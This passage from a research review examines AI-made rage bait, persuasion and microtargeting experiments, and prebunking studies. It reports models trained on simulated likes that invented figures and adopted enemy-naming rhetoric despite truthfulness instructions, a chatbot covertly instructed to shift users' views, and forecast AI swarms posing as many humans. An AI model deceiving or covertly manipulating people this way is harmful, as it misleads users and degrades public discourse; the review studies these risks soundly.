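Even when views are real, they overstate the number of people watching, because one person can watch many videos. For example, 500,000 regular viewers who each watched 90 videos would give the actors' channels 45 million views. Tani obtained the company's own statistics for one of the channels, which show that 85% of its viewers were in the United States, 80% were men and 80% were over 55. Three other channels had almost the same audience, so many of the same people may have been watching all four.

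None of these investigations measured whether viewers became angrier or came to think worse of their opponents. People who chose to watch videos about panicking Democrats may already have disliked Democrats, just as the Internet Research Agency's tweets mostly reached strong Republicans. Only a field experiment with such channels could show whether the videos had either effect. Without one, the falling cost of a post can be used to estimate how much more provocation people could make, but not how much more hostility it would cause.

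## Can AI learn what angers people and target it?

AI models can learn from an audience's choices, and in simulations this makes their posts more popular and sometimes less truthful. Personal details about the reader help much less. But nearly all of this research measures whether people change their opinions or which of two messages they prefer. There seems to be no published experiment on whether personal data or feedback makes AI better at angering people.

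"Targeting" covers three activities that need different information. Suppose a provocateur has a story about a planned mosque. Tailoring means rewriting the story for each reader, so that a parent reads about schools and a homeowner about house prices. Choosing whom to reach means showing one version to people who already complain about immigration. Learning from feedback means trying several versions and writing more like the one that got the biggest reaction.

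### Tailoring the message and choosing the reader

Researchers have studied tailoring as microtargeting. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that sent each participant's answers about their background and politics to GPT-4, which immediately wrote that person a message. In the experiment, which had 8,587 participants and covered four political issues, GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones had no detectable advantage over its best general message. One possible reason, quoted in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the result, is that even the leading models of the time could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups.

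A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalization gave a small advantage. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The simplest of three kinds of personalization gave the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The others also used nine facts such as age and party, either to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, a difference about five times the average gain from personalization.

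An AI told to use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own values, persuaded fewer people than one told simply to be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, also traced AI's advantage to the amount of information it can deliver quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A 15-second clip of a fake classroom is too short to deliver much information, so we can learn little from these results about how well AI can make rage bait.

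Some evidence is more favorable to tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that political ads matched to the reader's personality worked better than unmatched ones, and warned of a "manipulation machine" that could produce such ads automatically. The effect of tailoring may also depend on the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen messages changed opinions about a universal basic income, but only microtargeted messages clearly changed views on an immigration policy. Rage bait is often about immigration, so an average across hundreds of issues could hide a larger effect on that subject.

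Who sees a post may matter more to a provocateur than how it is worded, because a post that delights one group can infuriate another. Often the platform determines who sees it. The YouTube channels with paid actors drew mostly male viewers over 55, and the ranking system could have found those viewers without any personal data from the operator. None of the microtargeting experiments tests the platform's role, because the researchers decided who would see each message.

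### Does AI make people more hostile?

Provocation doesn't depend on changing anyone's opinion, so persuasion experiments can't show whether AI is good at it. Several studies measure feelings toward opponents, but most tested ways to improve those feelings, as in the experiment where talking with a chatbot made Americans warmer toward the other side.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) comes closest to testing an AI provocateur. Participants imagined being at a party with an outspoken acquaintance, played by a chatbot, which opened with a provocative remark and challenged them to reply. In one version the chatbot kept trying to win the argument, and in another it looked for common ground. But at the end of the dialogue, which typically lasted 16 minutes, it commented on the merits of the participant's arguments and invited them to reflect. A provocateur would do neither, so the experiment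 can't show the effect of the provocation alone.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to chatbots that either met or defied partisan expectations. A chatbot from the other party met expectations by disagreeing with the participant and defied them by agreeing. Conversations that defied expectations reduced polarization. Fake accounts that play opponents as stereotypes meet expectations, but comparing the two groups doesn't show whether this increases polarization or has no effect.

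*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that an AI told to strengthen those views could do so. This is mildly reassuring, although someone can become less sure about housing policy and still despise the other party. In experiments reported in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people felt less animosity toward the opposing side when they believed its message came from an AI. If hostile messages also provoke less animosity when people attribute them to an AI, a provocateur has a good reason to pose as a human.

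Other researchers use language models in place of human participants. In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (2026), ten simulated Republicans and one simulated non-partisan exchanged posts in 50 runs. In 62% of the runs, the non-partisan ended up with a high level of hatred for the out-group. This shows how language models behave when they play partisans. Testing whether humans respond the same way would require an experiment with people.

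### Learning from an audience's choices

The best-known experiment on feedback also used a simulated audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for likes. The procedure had five steps:

1. The model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. Its instructions were to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.
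2. Twenty simulated readers, all played by the model GPT-4o-mini, commented on the posts and chose the one they would like.
3. The researchers kept the post that most readers chose and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to write more posts like the winners. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.
5. The trained model then competed with its untrained self on 1,024 new articles.

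El and Zou report a 7.5% engagement boost along with 188.6% more disinformation, both from Qwen with text feedback. The engagement figure means that readers chose the trained model's post in 57.5% of pairings, where 50% would be a tie, not that the posts got 7.5% more likes.

The second figure is large because the starting rate was low. Another model checked each post for numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the article. It found them in 1.66% of posts written before training and 4.79% of those written afterward, or 17 and 49 posts in a set of 1,024. That increase of 3.13 percentage points is 188.6% of the original rate. If the rate had started at 20%, the same increase would have been a rise of only about 16%.

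| Model and training | Posts with invented numbers, before | After | Pairings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning posts only | 1.66% | 3.97% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 57.5% |
| Llama, winning posts only | 7.78% | 6.64% | 52.8% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 7.78% | 5.53% | 52.4% |

Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers, so gaining popularity doesn't always make posts less accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by details such as age and income, invented numbers became rarer in three of the four cases. The check was also crude. It flagged a post that said a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78, but would have missed a post that slandered the victims without using a number.

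In the same project, El and Zou also trained the models to write campaign speeches for simulated voters, and measured how many speeches used charged populist language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The share rose for both models, with both training methods and both kinds of audience, by a relative 6% to 25%. For Qwen with text feedback, it went from 26.7% to 29.9%. One candidate was described as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training, and as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it afterward. Nobody had told the model to name an enemy. It learned to do so from the simulated voters' choices, much as people learn to post outrage from the likes they get.

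The same process explains why the instruction to stay truthful didn't prevent the invented numbers. Training rewarded whichever post won, and the readers' instructions mentioned no article to check the facts against. Instructions can work well when training doesn't work against them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could talk Americans into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them.

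#### How far to trust simulated readers

One model played all 20 readers, working from short biographies of characters that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so the readers may have shared that model's taste in writing. They also had to choose one of two posts, while a real person can scroll past both, look up the facts or write a furious reply. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication. They tested their results on people only for product descriptions, where 38 participants preferred the trained version in 56% of 925 choices, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. That is decent evidence about shopping, but it doesn't show that simulated readers can predict human anger, and the social media task rewarded likes rather than anger.

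Feedback from real people can improve AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 human conversations to train a program that predicted which reply would change a person's opinion most. Letting it choose the replies made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, close to the effect of personalization. Across the project, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

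Account owners already do a slower version of this themselves. The Independent reports that many accounts posting racist AI clips used to post soothing AI videos of clouds or of glass being cut. Their owners seem to have switched to whatever earned clicks, which they could judge from view counts alone.

### Rage bait without a provocateur

AI can also produce infuriating content when no human intends to provoke. *AI generation of rage bait* (2025), published in *New Media & Society*, uses digital ethnography, the close observation of online life, to examine automatically generated rage bait on a question-and-answer site. It argues that AI tools meant to increase engagement are contributing to online abuse.

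Boing Boing (2025) gives an example of the genre from the question-and-answer site Quora, in which readers must imagine skydiving with a baby who refuses to open his parachute until they renounce atheism and accept Jesus. Boing Boing blames such absurd questions on Quora's struggle to make a profit, since people who stay to answer them also see advertisements. If so, the site has a commercial reason to keep them, even if nobody there wants Christians and atheists to quarrel.

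Such cases don't fit the definition of outrage provocation, which requires intent, but the reader's experience may be the same. The provocateur's motive is also a poor guide to remedies here, because there is no provocateur to expose or stop paying. Ethnography is a good way to discover this kind of harm, but it can't establish how common the harm is or whether questions from a machine anger people more than questions from humans.

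### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, predict that a single system will combine tailoring content, choosing an audience and learning from feedback. The article, published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they post, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

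People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so an AI swarm posing as thousands of independent people could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. It could also tell each community a different story, in its own language, making it harder for communities to agree. Harmless swarms might not be able to counter these effects, because platforms often reward outrage and fear over civil messages, and honest campaigners can't use deception.

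Some of this has already happened. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train models on it.

The article's most alarming claims are forecasts. It says that swarms "may" run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions faster than any human team could, and it calls its predictions of harm to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments act. The campaigns researchers have caught so far have only some of a swarm's abilities. For example, the accounts in the network of 400 on X contradicted themselves, which lasting identities and memories should prevent.

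The experiments by Brady and colleagues give some support to the idea that fake crowds could provoke real outrage. Participants copied the outrage they saw in a mock feed, and a swarm could fill a real feed with it. The forecast also includes harassment, which requires no persuasion. Thousands of fake people could abuse a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

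A field experiment found little support for the idea that AI could shift opinion gradually and unnoticed. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

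Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the 1-point shift runs from 1.6 points away from the intended position to 3.7 points toward it, so the true effect could easily be zero.

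The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. But fading is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

A larger problem for the covert chatbot was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service. Those who did encounter its arguments shifted their views by an estimated 0.068 SD, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic heard more of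 its arguments but were no more persuaded, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

Provoking outrage unnoticed would be even harder in a private chat. Immigration accounted for only 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion for 0.04%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. Participants also noticed the covert chatbot's bias slightly more often and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

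These results cast more doubt on quiet persuasion by a chatbot's owner than on persuasion by swarms. A swarm can post in a feed without waiting for the reader to raise the subject, and it would rely on appearing to be many people who share an opinion, which a single assistant can't do. Being noticed also matters less to a provocateur, since an angry accusation of bias is still a reply. Velez and colleagues measured opinions on a policy that few Americans feel strongly about and did not test whether a chatbot could make people angry at one another.

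Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives a broader reason for doubt. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champion debaters, yet there is no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies. A large effect on an election would be hard to miss, so the lack of evidence suggests there hasn't been one. We can infer less about anger, because the investigations of AI-made rage bait did not measure it.

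## Does prebunking work against outrage?

Prebunking helps people recognize manipulation when someone asks them to look for it. It also slightly reduces what they say they would share, but that effect can disappear when they scroll through a mixed feed. Experiments on hostile writing found no effect, and none of the main studies shows that prebunking makes people feel warmer toward their opponents.

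### How inoculation works

Most prebunking follows inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. McGuire thought people could build up resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to a virus, by meeting a weakened version of a misleading argument together with the reasons it is wrong. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* divides the treatment into a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation of what they are likely to say. In one experiment it describes, researchers warned people that some political actors mislead the public about climate change, and gave them the facts before showing them the misinformation. This gave partial protection.

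That method requires knowing the false claim in advance, which is impractical when AI can produce a new fake scene every day. Many researchers therefore teach people to recognize manipulation techniques instead. Someone who has learned how a post can use one person's bad behavior to condemn a whole group should be able to spot the trick whether the target is Muslims, Christians or landlords.

A 90-second video on polarization, which Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, wrote and tested, comes close to a lesson about rage bait. It has four parts:

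1. **Definition.** The narrator explains that polarization means deliberately trying to divide viewers into opposing groups.
2. **Weakened example.** A news story accuses a lover of pineapple pizza of horrific and possibly illegal acts with a pizza, and suggests that such people are a danger to children.
3. **Refutation.** The narrator explains that manipulators can search the web for rare cases of bad behavior and present them as typical of a group, to get engagement or make an audience angry.
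4. **Warning.** Viewers should suspect manipulation if a post makes them feel upset and outraged at a particular group.

The example is silly on purpose. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes five earlier videos that also used jokes, including a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers wanted to avoid any appearance of political bias, which could make viewers defensive.

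### Recognizing manipulation

The five videos covered emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones), scapegoating and personal attacks. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of these videos or a control video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented posts, each randomly shown in a manipulative or neutral version. The inoculation videos improved people's ability to tell the two versions apart by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effect was smallest for scapegoating, the technique closest to anti-immigrant rage bait, perhaps because people who hadn't seen the video already recognized scapegoating fairly well.

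The videos had smaller effects on what people said they would share. The emotional-language video improved these choices by 0.21 SD, while the scapegoating video's 0.11 SD improvement was not statistically significant.

Biddlestone and colleagues got similar results when they tested their videos on 1,583 people in Britain. People who saw the polarization video rated divisive posts 0.41 SD more manipulative than the control group did. They were also better at telling divisive posts from ordinary ones, but only by 0.20 SD. As a side effect, they became somewhat more suspicious of the ordinary posts that the researchers had paired with conspiracy theories.

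#### YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements that people could skip. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a headline such as "Horrific TV show inspiring kids to do dangerous stunts across the country!" and asked which technique the headline used. The researchers compared 11,432 answers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen either video.

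The viewers recognized the techniques about 5% more often. An effect of this size would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 54.5%, slightly less than the smallest improvement the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The effect was about half as large for the emotional-language video, which matters more for outrage. But each view cost only about 5 cents, so if the people who answered were typical viewers, each additional person who recognized a technique cost about a dollar.

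Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on Instagram in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. They showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement that warned about fearmongering, using the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. One to ten days later, users saw a poll with another made-up headline and two possible answers. Among those who had seen the advertisement, 59.6% identified the emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap had not shrunk.

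There are several reasons to doubt that the advertisement caused the whole difference. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow true random assignment, and the researchers polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the advertisement. To get 403 answers from each group, they had to target 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the other, or about 2 responses per 1,000 users against 9. The people who had watched the advertisement may have been more interested in the subject. The control group also did worse than a coin toss would have, so many of them may have misunderstood the question.

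The five-month result is a further reason for caution, because inoculation usually wears off. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports that the effect of written inoculation had weakened after about 30 days. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the effect of a 19-second advertisement might last longer because it teaches only one simple lesson. But the gap between the two groups would also persist if they contained different kinds of people from the start.

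Emotion is an imperfect sign of manipulation. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a post can be emotional without being misleading, but reply that its author could have presented the same facts without exploiting people's feelings. This reply is convincing for the yoga headline, but less so for a true report of police officers beating a prisoner, where anger may be the right response. A viewer who has learned to treat outrage at a group as a warning sign might dismiss that report.

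#### Better judgment or more suspicion?

The field tests on YouTube and Instagram can't show whether prebunking helped people recognize manipulation or only made them more suspicious, because all the headlines in the tests were manipulative. Suppose someone looks at ten manipulative posts and ten ordinary ones, and labels six of the manipulative posts and three of the ordinary ones as manipulative. After a useful lesson, they might label eight and three. After a lesson that only made them more suspicious, they might label eight and five, and they would be no better at telling the two kinds apart. A test that used only manipulative posts would record the same improvement in both cases, from six to eight.

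*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. Inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content, without making them more distrustful in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal of an earlier, smaller reanalysis, which had found that the games made people more suspicious without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

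The rebuttal hasn't settled the matter. Another team pooled 30 prebunking experiments and concluded that inoculation only made people more willing to call things false. Two members of Simchon's team, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also helped make the YouTube videos, so they have a stake in the answer.

Most of the evidence also comes from the first few minutes after the lesson. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reviewed 42 studies, of which 35 measured the effect immediately. Only 12 measured people's intention to share misinformation.

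### Judging what is true

Recognizing manipulation doesn't necessarily help people judge what is true, because both true and false headlines can be written with or without it. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of this with 7,286 people. The studies used headlines based on real news and real falsehoods, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The inoculation video helped people spot the manipulation, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to consider accuracy. Even then, the gain came from more belief in true headlines.

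Someone could therefore recognize the fake classroom clip as an attempt to make them angry and still believe that the lesson took place. They might share it to show others what they think schools are doing.

Guo, Ye and colleagues tested a broader lesson in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). They used a language model to help identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and group identity. About 65% of the claims used an emotional appeal.

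The researchers then randomly gave 749 American adults one of five briefings. The full briefing described the 13 groups, let participants practice on three claims, and reminded them that a persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims about the news. An AI model generated the 13 false claims.

With the full briefing, the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider on a 7-point scale than with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. For claims on subjects participants found unfamiliar, the gap was 0.42 points wider, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.80. This is mildly encouraging for AI-made rage bait, which often shows events viewers have never heard of. Belief in true claims was the same under all the briefings, so the briefings did not make people cynical.

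The reminder made a big difference to one of the language models Guo and colleagues also tested. Given the list of strategies without the reminder, the model rated true claims as less believable and became worse at separating them from false ones. With the reminder, it improved. The human participants didn't become more cynical even without the reminder, but a badly worded lesson could cause the kind of mistake the model made.

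Inoculation is one of several ways to improve people's judgment of headlines. *Combating misinformation*, a study with 33,233 American participants, compared nine interventions in an identical setting, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of them helped people tell accurate headlines from false or misleading ones, both when judging accuracy and when choosing what to share. Because quite different interventions can work, an improvement after an inoculation video is only weak evidence for the vaccine analogy. The video may help simply by making people think about the quality of what they read.

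### Clicking, sharing and writing

A platform's ranking system responds to what people do with a post, even if they recognize it as manipulative. Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, came closest to testing prebunking on rage bait about political opponents. In their video, they explain how posts use scapegoating, personal attacks and emotional language against the other side, with "people in red ties" and "people in blue ties" as the two camps. They also argue that spreading such posts damages democracy and society. They hoped the video would weaken people's motives for attacking opponents.

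In two British experiments, with 760 and 864 participants, people who identified with a side in the Brexit debate saw two headlines that suited their views. One headline insulted the opposing side, and the second only argued about the issue. People who had seen the prebunking video said they were less likely to click on or share the headlines, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was about the same for both headlines. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible problem because a healthy democracy needs people to share arguments about issues.

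Inoculation worked better in the American experiment. There, 1,652 Democrats and Republicans read either a short inoculation text or a text about the US government, then saw headlines about abortion, mostly as news sites had published them. The inoculation reduced their stated willingness to like or share the headlines by roughly 0.35 SD, and by more for hostile headlines. Smith and colleagues speculate that the countries' results may have differed because Brexit was fading as an issue, while the Supreme Court had recently overturned the constitutional right to abortion.

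All three experiments measured only intentions. Smith and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.44 between what people say they would share and what they do share.

#### What people wrote

Three more experiments, with 1,878 Americans, tested whether inoculation makes people's own writing less hostile. In two of them, participants wrote at least 80 words about abortion. In the third, they replied to a post from the opposing side. Supporters of abortion rights, for example, answered a post that called abortion murder. Software measured how close participants' wording was to a dictionary of hostile political language. The video made no detectable difference in any experiment.

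Smith and colleagues suggest that the video may have put too little responsibility on viewers, because it attributes divisive content to "hate pushers" and says little about the hostile things viewers might write themselves. Participants may also have been polite because they knew researchers would read their answers, which would leave little hostility for the video to reduce. The software may also have missed some hostility because it averaged over all the words in a text, so one vicious sentence in an otherwise calm paragraph would have barely changed the score.

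Writing a hostile reply also differs from sharing a headline. Someone who has just read an accusation that they support murder has a personal reason to answer, and a lesson about manipulative headlines doesn't remove that reason. This is a serious gap in prebunking as a defense against outrage, because outrage spreads partly through angry replies.

The British participants also rated the other side on a feeling thermometer after watching the video. The article reports only the results for its main hypotheses, which concern engagement, so it doesn't show whether the video made people feel warmer toward the other side.

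#### What happens in a mixed feed

Smith and colleagues showed participants one headline at a time and asked about each, but on a real platform nobody asks users about the posts they see. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested the emotional-language video from the YouTube campaign in a simulated feed. Participants scrolled through some posts, watched either this video or one on a subject such as bananas or curling, and then kept scrolling. They could like or share any post, and nobody told them to look for manipulation.

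| Posts in the feed after the video | Participants | Effect on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 real tweets | 953 | None detected |
| 60 real tweets | 962 | None detected |
| 60 invented posts, with five kinds of manipulation | 951 | None detected |
| 27 invented posts, with emotional manipulation as the only kind | 966 | 0.16 SD less sharing |

The effect in the last experiment is close to the 0.21 SD that Roozenbeek and colleagues found when they asked people about one post at a time. A scrolling feed alone therefore doesn't eliminate the effect, but it disappeared when the feed also contained other kinds of manipulation, such as personal attacks and scapegoating.

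Wang and colleagues connect this with what psychologists call the transfer problem, the difficulty of applying a lesson in a new situation. A student who can solve every problem on a worksheet headed "Quadratic equations" may not notice that a question about a falling ball requires one. Similarly, a feed keeps reminding people of the lesson when all its manipulative posts use the technique from the video, but not when the posts are more varied.

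The two experiments with real tweets are weaker evidence against prebunking. The researchers chose tweets with strongly positive or negative language, which isn't necessarily manipulative. A viewer who understood the lesson would have no reason to avoid sharing a joyful tweet about a holiday, for example. The third experiment doesn't have this problem, because it used the same sort of manipulative posts as the original tests.

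In other respects, Wang and colleagues tested the video under favorable conditions. Participants couldn't skip it, the sound was on by default in all but the first of these experiments, and the posts appeared immediately afterward. The video also had no consistent effect on how long people looked at emotional posts, so it probably wouldn't have led a ranking system that counts viewing time to demote them.

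### When a dislike still counts

People who recognize a manipulative post may react to it more. O’Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) found this pattern in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, using headlines that exaggerate the dangers of climate change, for example by writing "climate apocalypse" instead of "climate crisis". They randomly assigned 521 people in Britain to watch either an inoculation video with some climate examples or a drawing video. Participants then scrolled through a simulated feed with four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four headlines on other subjects.

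Inoculation clearly improved people's recognition of manipulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, inoculated participants rated the doom headlines 5.34 for manipulation, compared with 4.40 in the control group. Both groups rated the ordinary climate headlines at about 3.3, so inoculation did not make people suspicious of climate news in general. Discernment improved by 0.68 SD.

The effects on behavior were mixed. Inoculated people shared fewer of the four doom headlines than the control group did, an average of 0.18 versus 0.32 per person. But they gave more dislikes (1.08 versus 0.61) and more often flagged the posts as a problem (0.23 versus 0.06). Counting shares, dislikes, flags, likes and comments together, they averaged 2.24 reactions to the doom headlines, versus 2.02 in the control group.

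Like an angry reply, a dislike can help a post rise if the ranking system counts every reaction. Applying three invented scoring rules to the averages found by O’Boyle and colleagues gives quite different results:

| Scoring rule | Control group | Inoculated group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reaction earns 1 point | 2.02 | 2.24 | Up 11% |
| A share earns 5 points, any other reaction 1 | 3.30 | 2.96 | Down 10% |
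| Likes, comments and shares earn 1 point, dislikes and flags nothing | 1.35 | 0.93 | Down 31% |

Prebunking would push the doom headlines up the feed under the first rule, even though fewer people chose to pass them on, and well down under the third. For prebunking to reduce the spread of rage bait, a platform would therefore have to avoid counting signs of disapproval in a post's favor.

The study is a limited guide to outrage. Climate doom makes people frightened or hopeless more than angry at anyone. The feed was also narrow, with two-thirds of the headlines about climate change, so it resembled the only feed in which Wang and colleagues found an effect. The drop in sharing was small enough that its margin of error included zero.

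O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people's politics strongly affect what they consider manipulative. In the control group, right-leaning participants gave ordinary climate headlines an average rating of 4.00, almost the same as left-leaning participants gave the doom headlines (3.99). Inoculation made both groups more critical of the doom headlines but did not remove the difference between left and right. People with opposing politics could therefore take the same lesson about manipulation and still disagree about which posts are rage bait.

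### Two campaigns on X

The most realistic test of prebunking measured what people posted on X, then called Twitter. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 967,640 users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation. They ran two advertising campaigns, with a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation for one group and a video about how children learn for the other. They expected people who saw the inoculation video to post less angry and fearful content and fewer links to unreliable sites.

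They found neither change. In the first campaign, 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites. In the second, the groups did not differ meaningfully in how much anger, fear or sadness their tweets and retweets expressed. A few hourly comparisons were statistically significant, but those differences were the opposite of the intended effect, and with 576 comparisons some would be significant by chance.

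#### Why the null result says little

Few of the people whose tweets the researchers analyzed had seen the video. For privacy reasons, X targeted only about 30% of the users on the researchers' lists and replaced the rest with other people. About a quarter of the targets watched the video, so at most about 7.5% of the people on the lists had seen it, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones.

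Suppose the video worked very well and cut viewers' angry posts by 10%, from 100 per 1,000 posts to 90. If only 7.5% of the group watched it, the group's average would fall only to 99.25 per 1,000.

Such a small difference is extremely hard to detect. An experiment with about 1,600 people in each group would normally detect an effect of 0.1 SD. If only 7.5% of the treatment group receive the treatment, the average effect shrinks to 0.0075 SD, about 13 times smaller. The number of people needed grows with the square of that reduction, so the experiment needs about 178 times as many, or 280,000 per group. The second campaign had 323,993 people on each list, but only about 155,000 of them were available for advertising. X may also have shown the inoculation video to some of the control group, which would reduce the difference further. The campaigns don't show that the video failed, because this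 method could easily have missed a real effect.

The researchers also asked users directly whether they had become better at spotting manipulation. They found no improvement, but got only 68 valid answers. They had planned a third study, but the money left in their advertising account disappeared overnight.

Roozenbeek and colleagues used the noisy data to show how easily a field study could produce a false success. They compared the groups over periods ranging from an hour on either side of the campaign's start to the full span of their data. Most of the emotions they measured differed significantly over the full span, but the differences almost vanished in the one-hour comparison, and some changed direction over the periods in between. The long-run differences were almost certainly not real effects, because earlier research had found that this video's effect on recognition fades within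 48 hours. A researcher who picked the most favorable period after seeing the data could report almost any result. The remedy is to choose the period in advance, based on how long the effect should last.

Lin, Garro and colleagues ran randomized trials on Twitter and with 33 million Facebook users. They showed that ads with a simple reminder about accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation. Prebunking videos should be tested as rigorously.

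#### How many people could change?

Even a perfect experiment might find only a small effect, because a single video can change the sharing behavior of only a few people. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe a chain of conditions. A user must:

- share unwanted content in the first place
- do so carelessly or by mistake, and not out of conviction
- be open to a lesson
- watch it and understand it
- come across such content before the effect wears off
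- be about to share it when the lesson comes to mind

If each condition held for half of the people who met the previous one, fewer than 2 users in 100 would change their behavior. The second condition is likely to exclude many more than half. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation do so for partisan reasons, and very few out of ignorance. Partisan motives are probably at least as common among people who share rage bait about their opponents.

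A lesson can also change behavior in unintended ways. Roozenbeek and colleagues discuss a quiz that taught people to recognize trolls. People who took it retweeted less of everything in the following week, perhaps because they had become unsure what to trust. Less retweeting would reduce the spread of rage bait, but also of ordinary news and corrections.

The researchers point out that other behaviors matter besides sharing. People share only a tiny fraction of what they see, so a lesson might do more good by helping them scroll past a provocation without reading it. Viewing times could show whether this happens. Wang and colleagues found no consistent change in viewing time in their simulated feed, but a platform such as YouTube could measure whether people stop watching manipulative videos sooner after a prebunking advertisement.

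## Does humor work against provocation?

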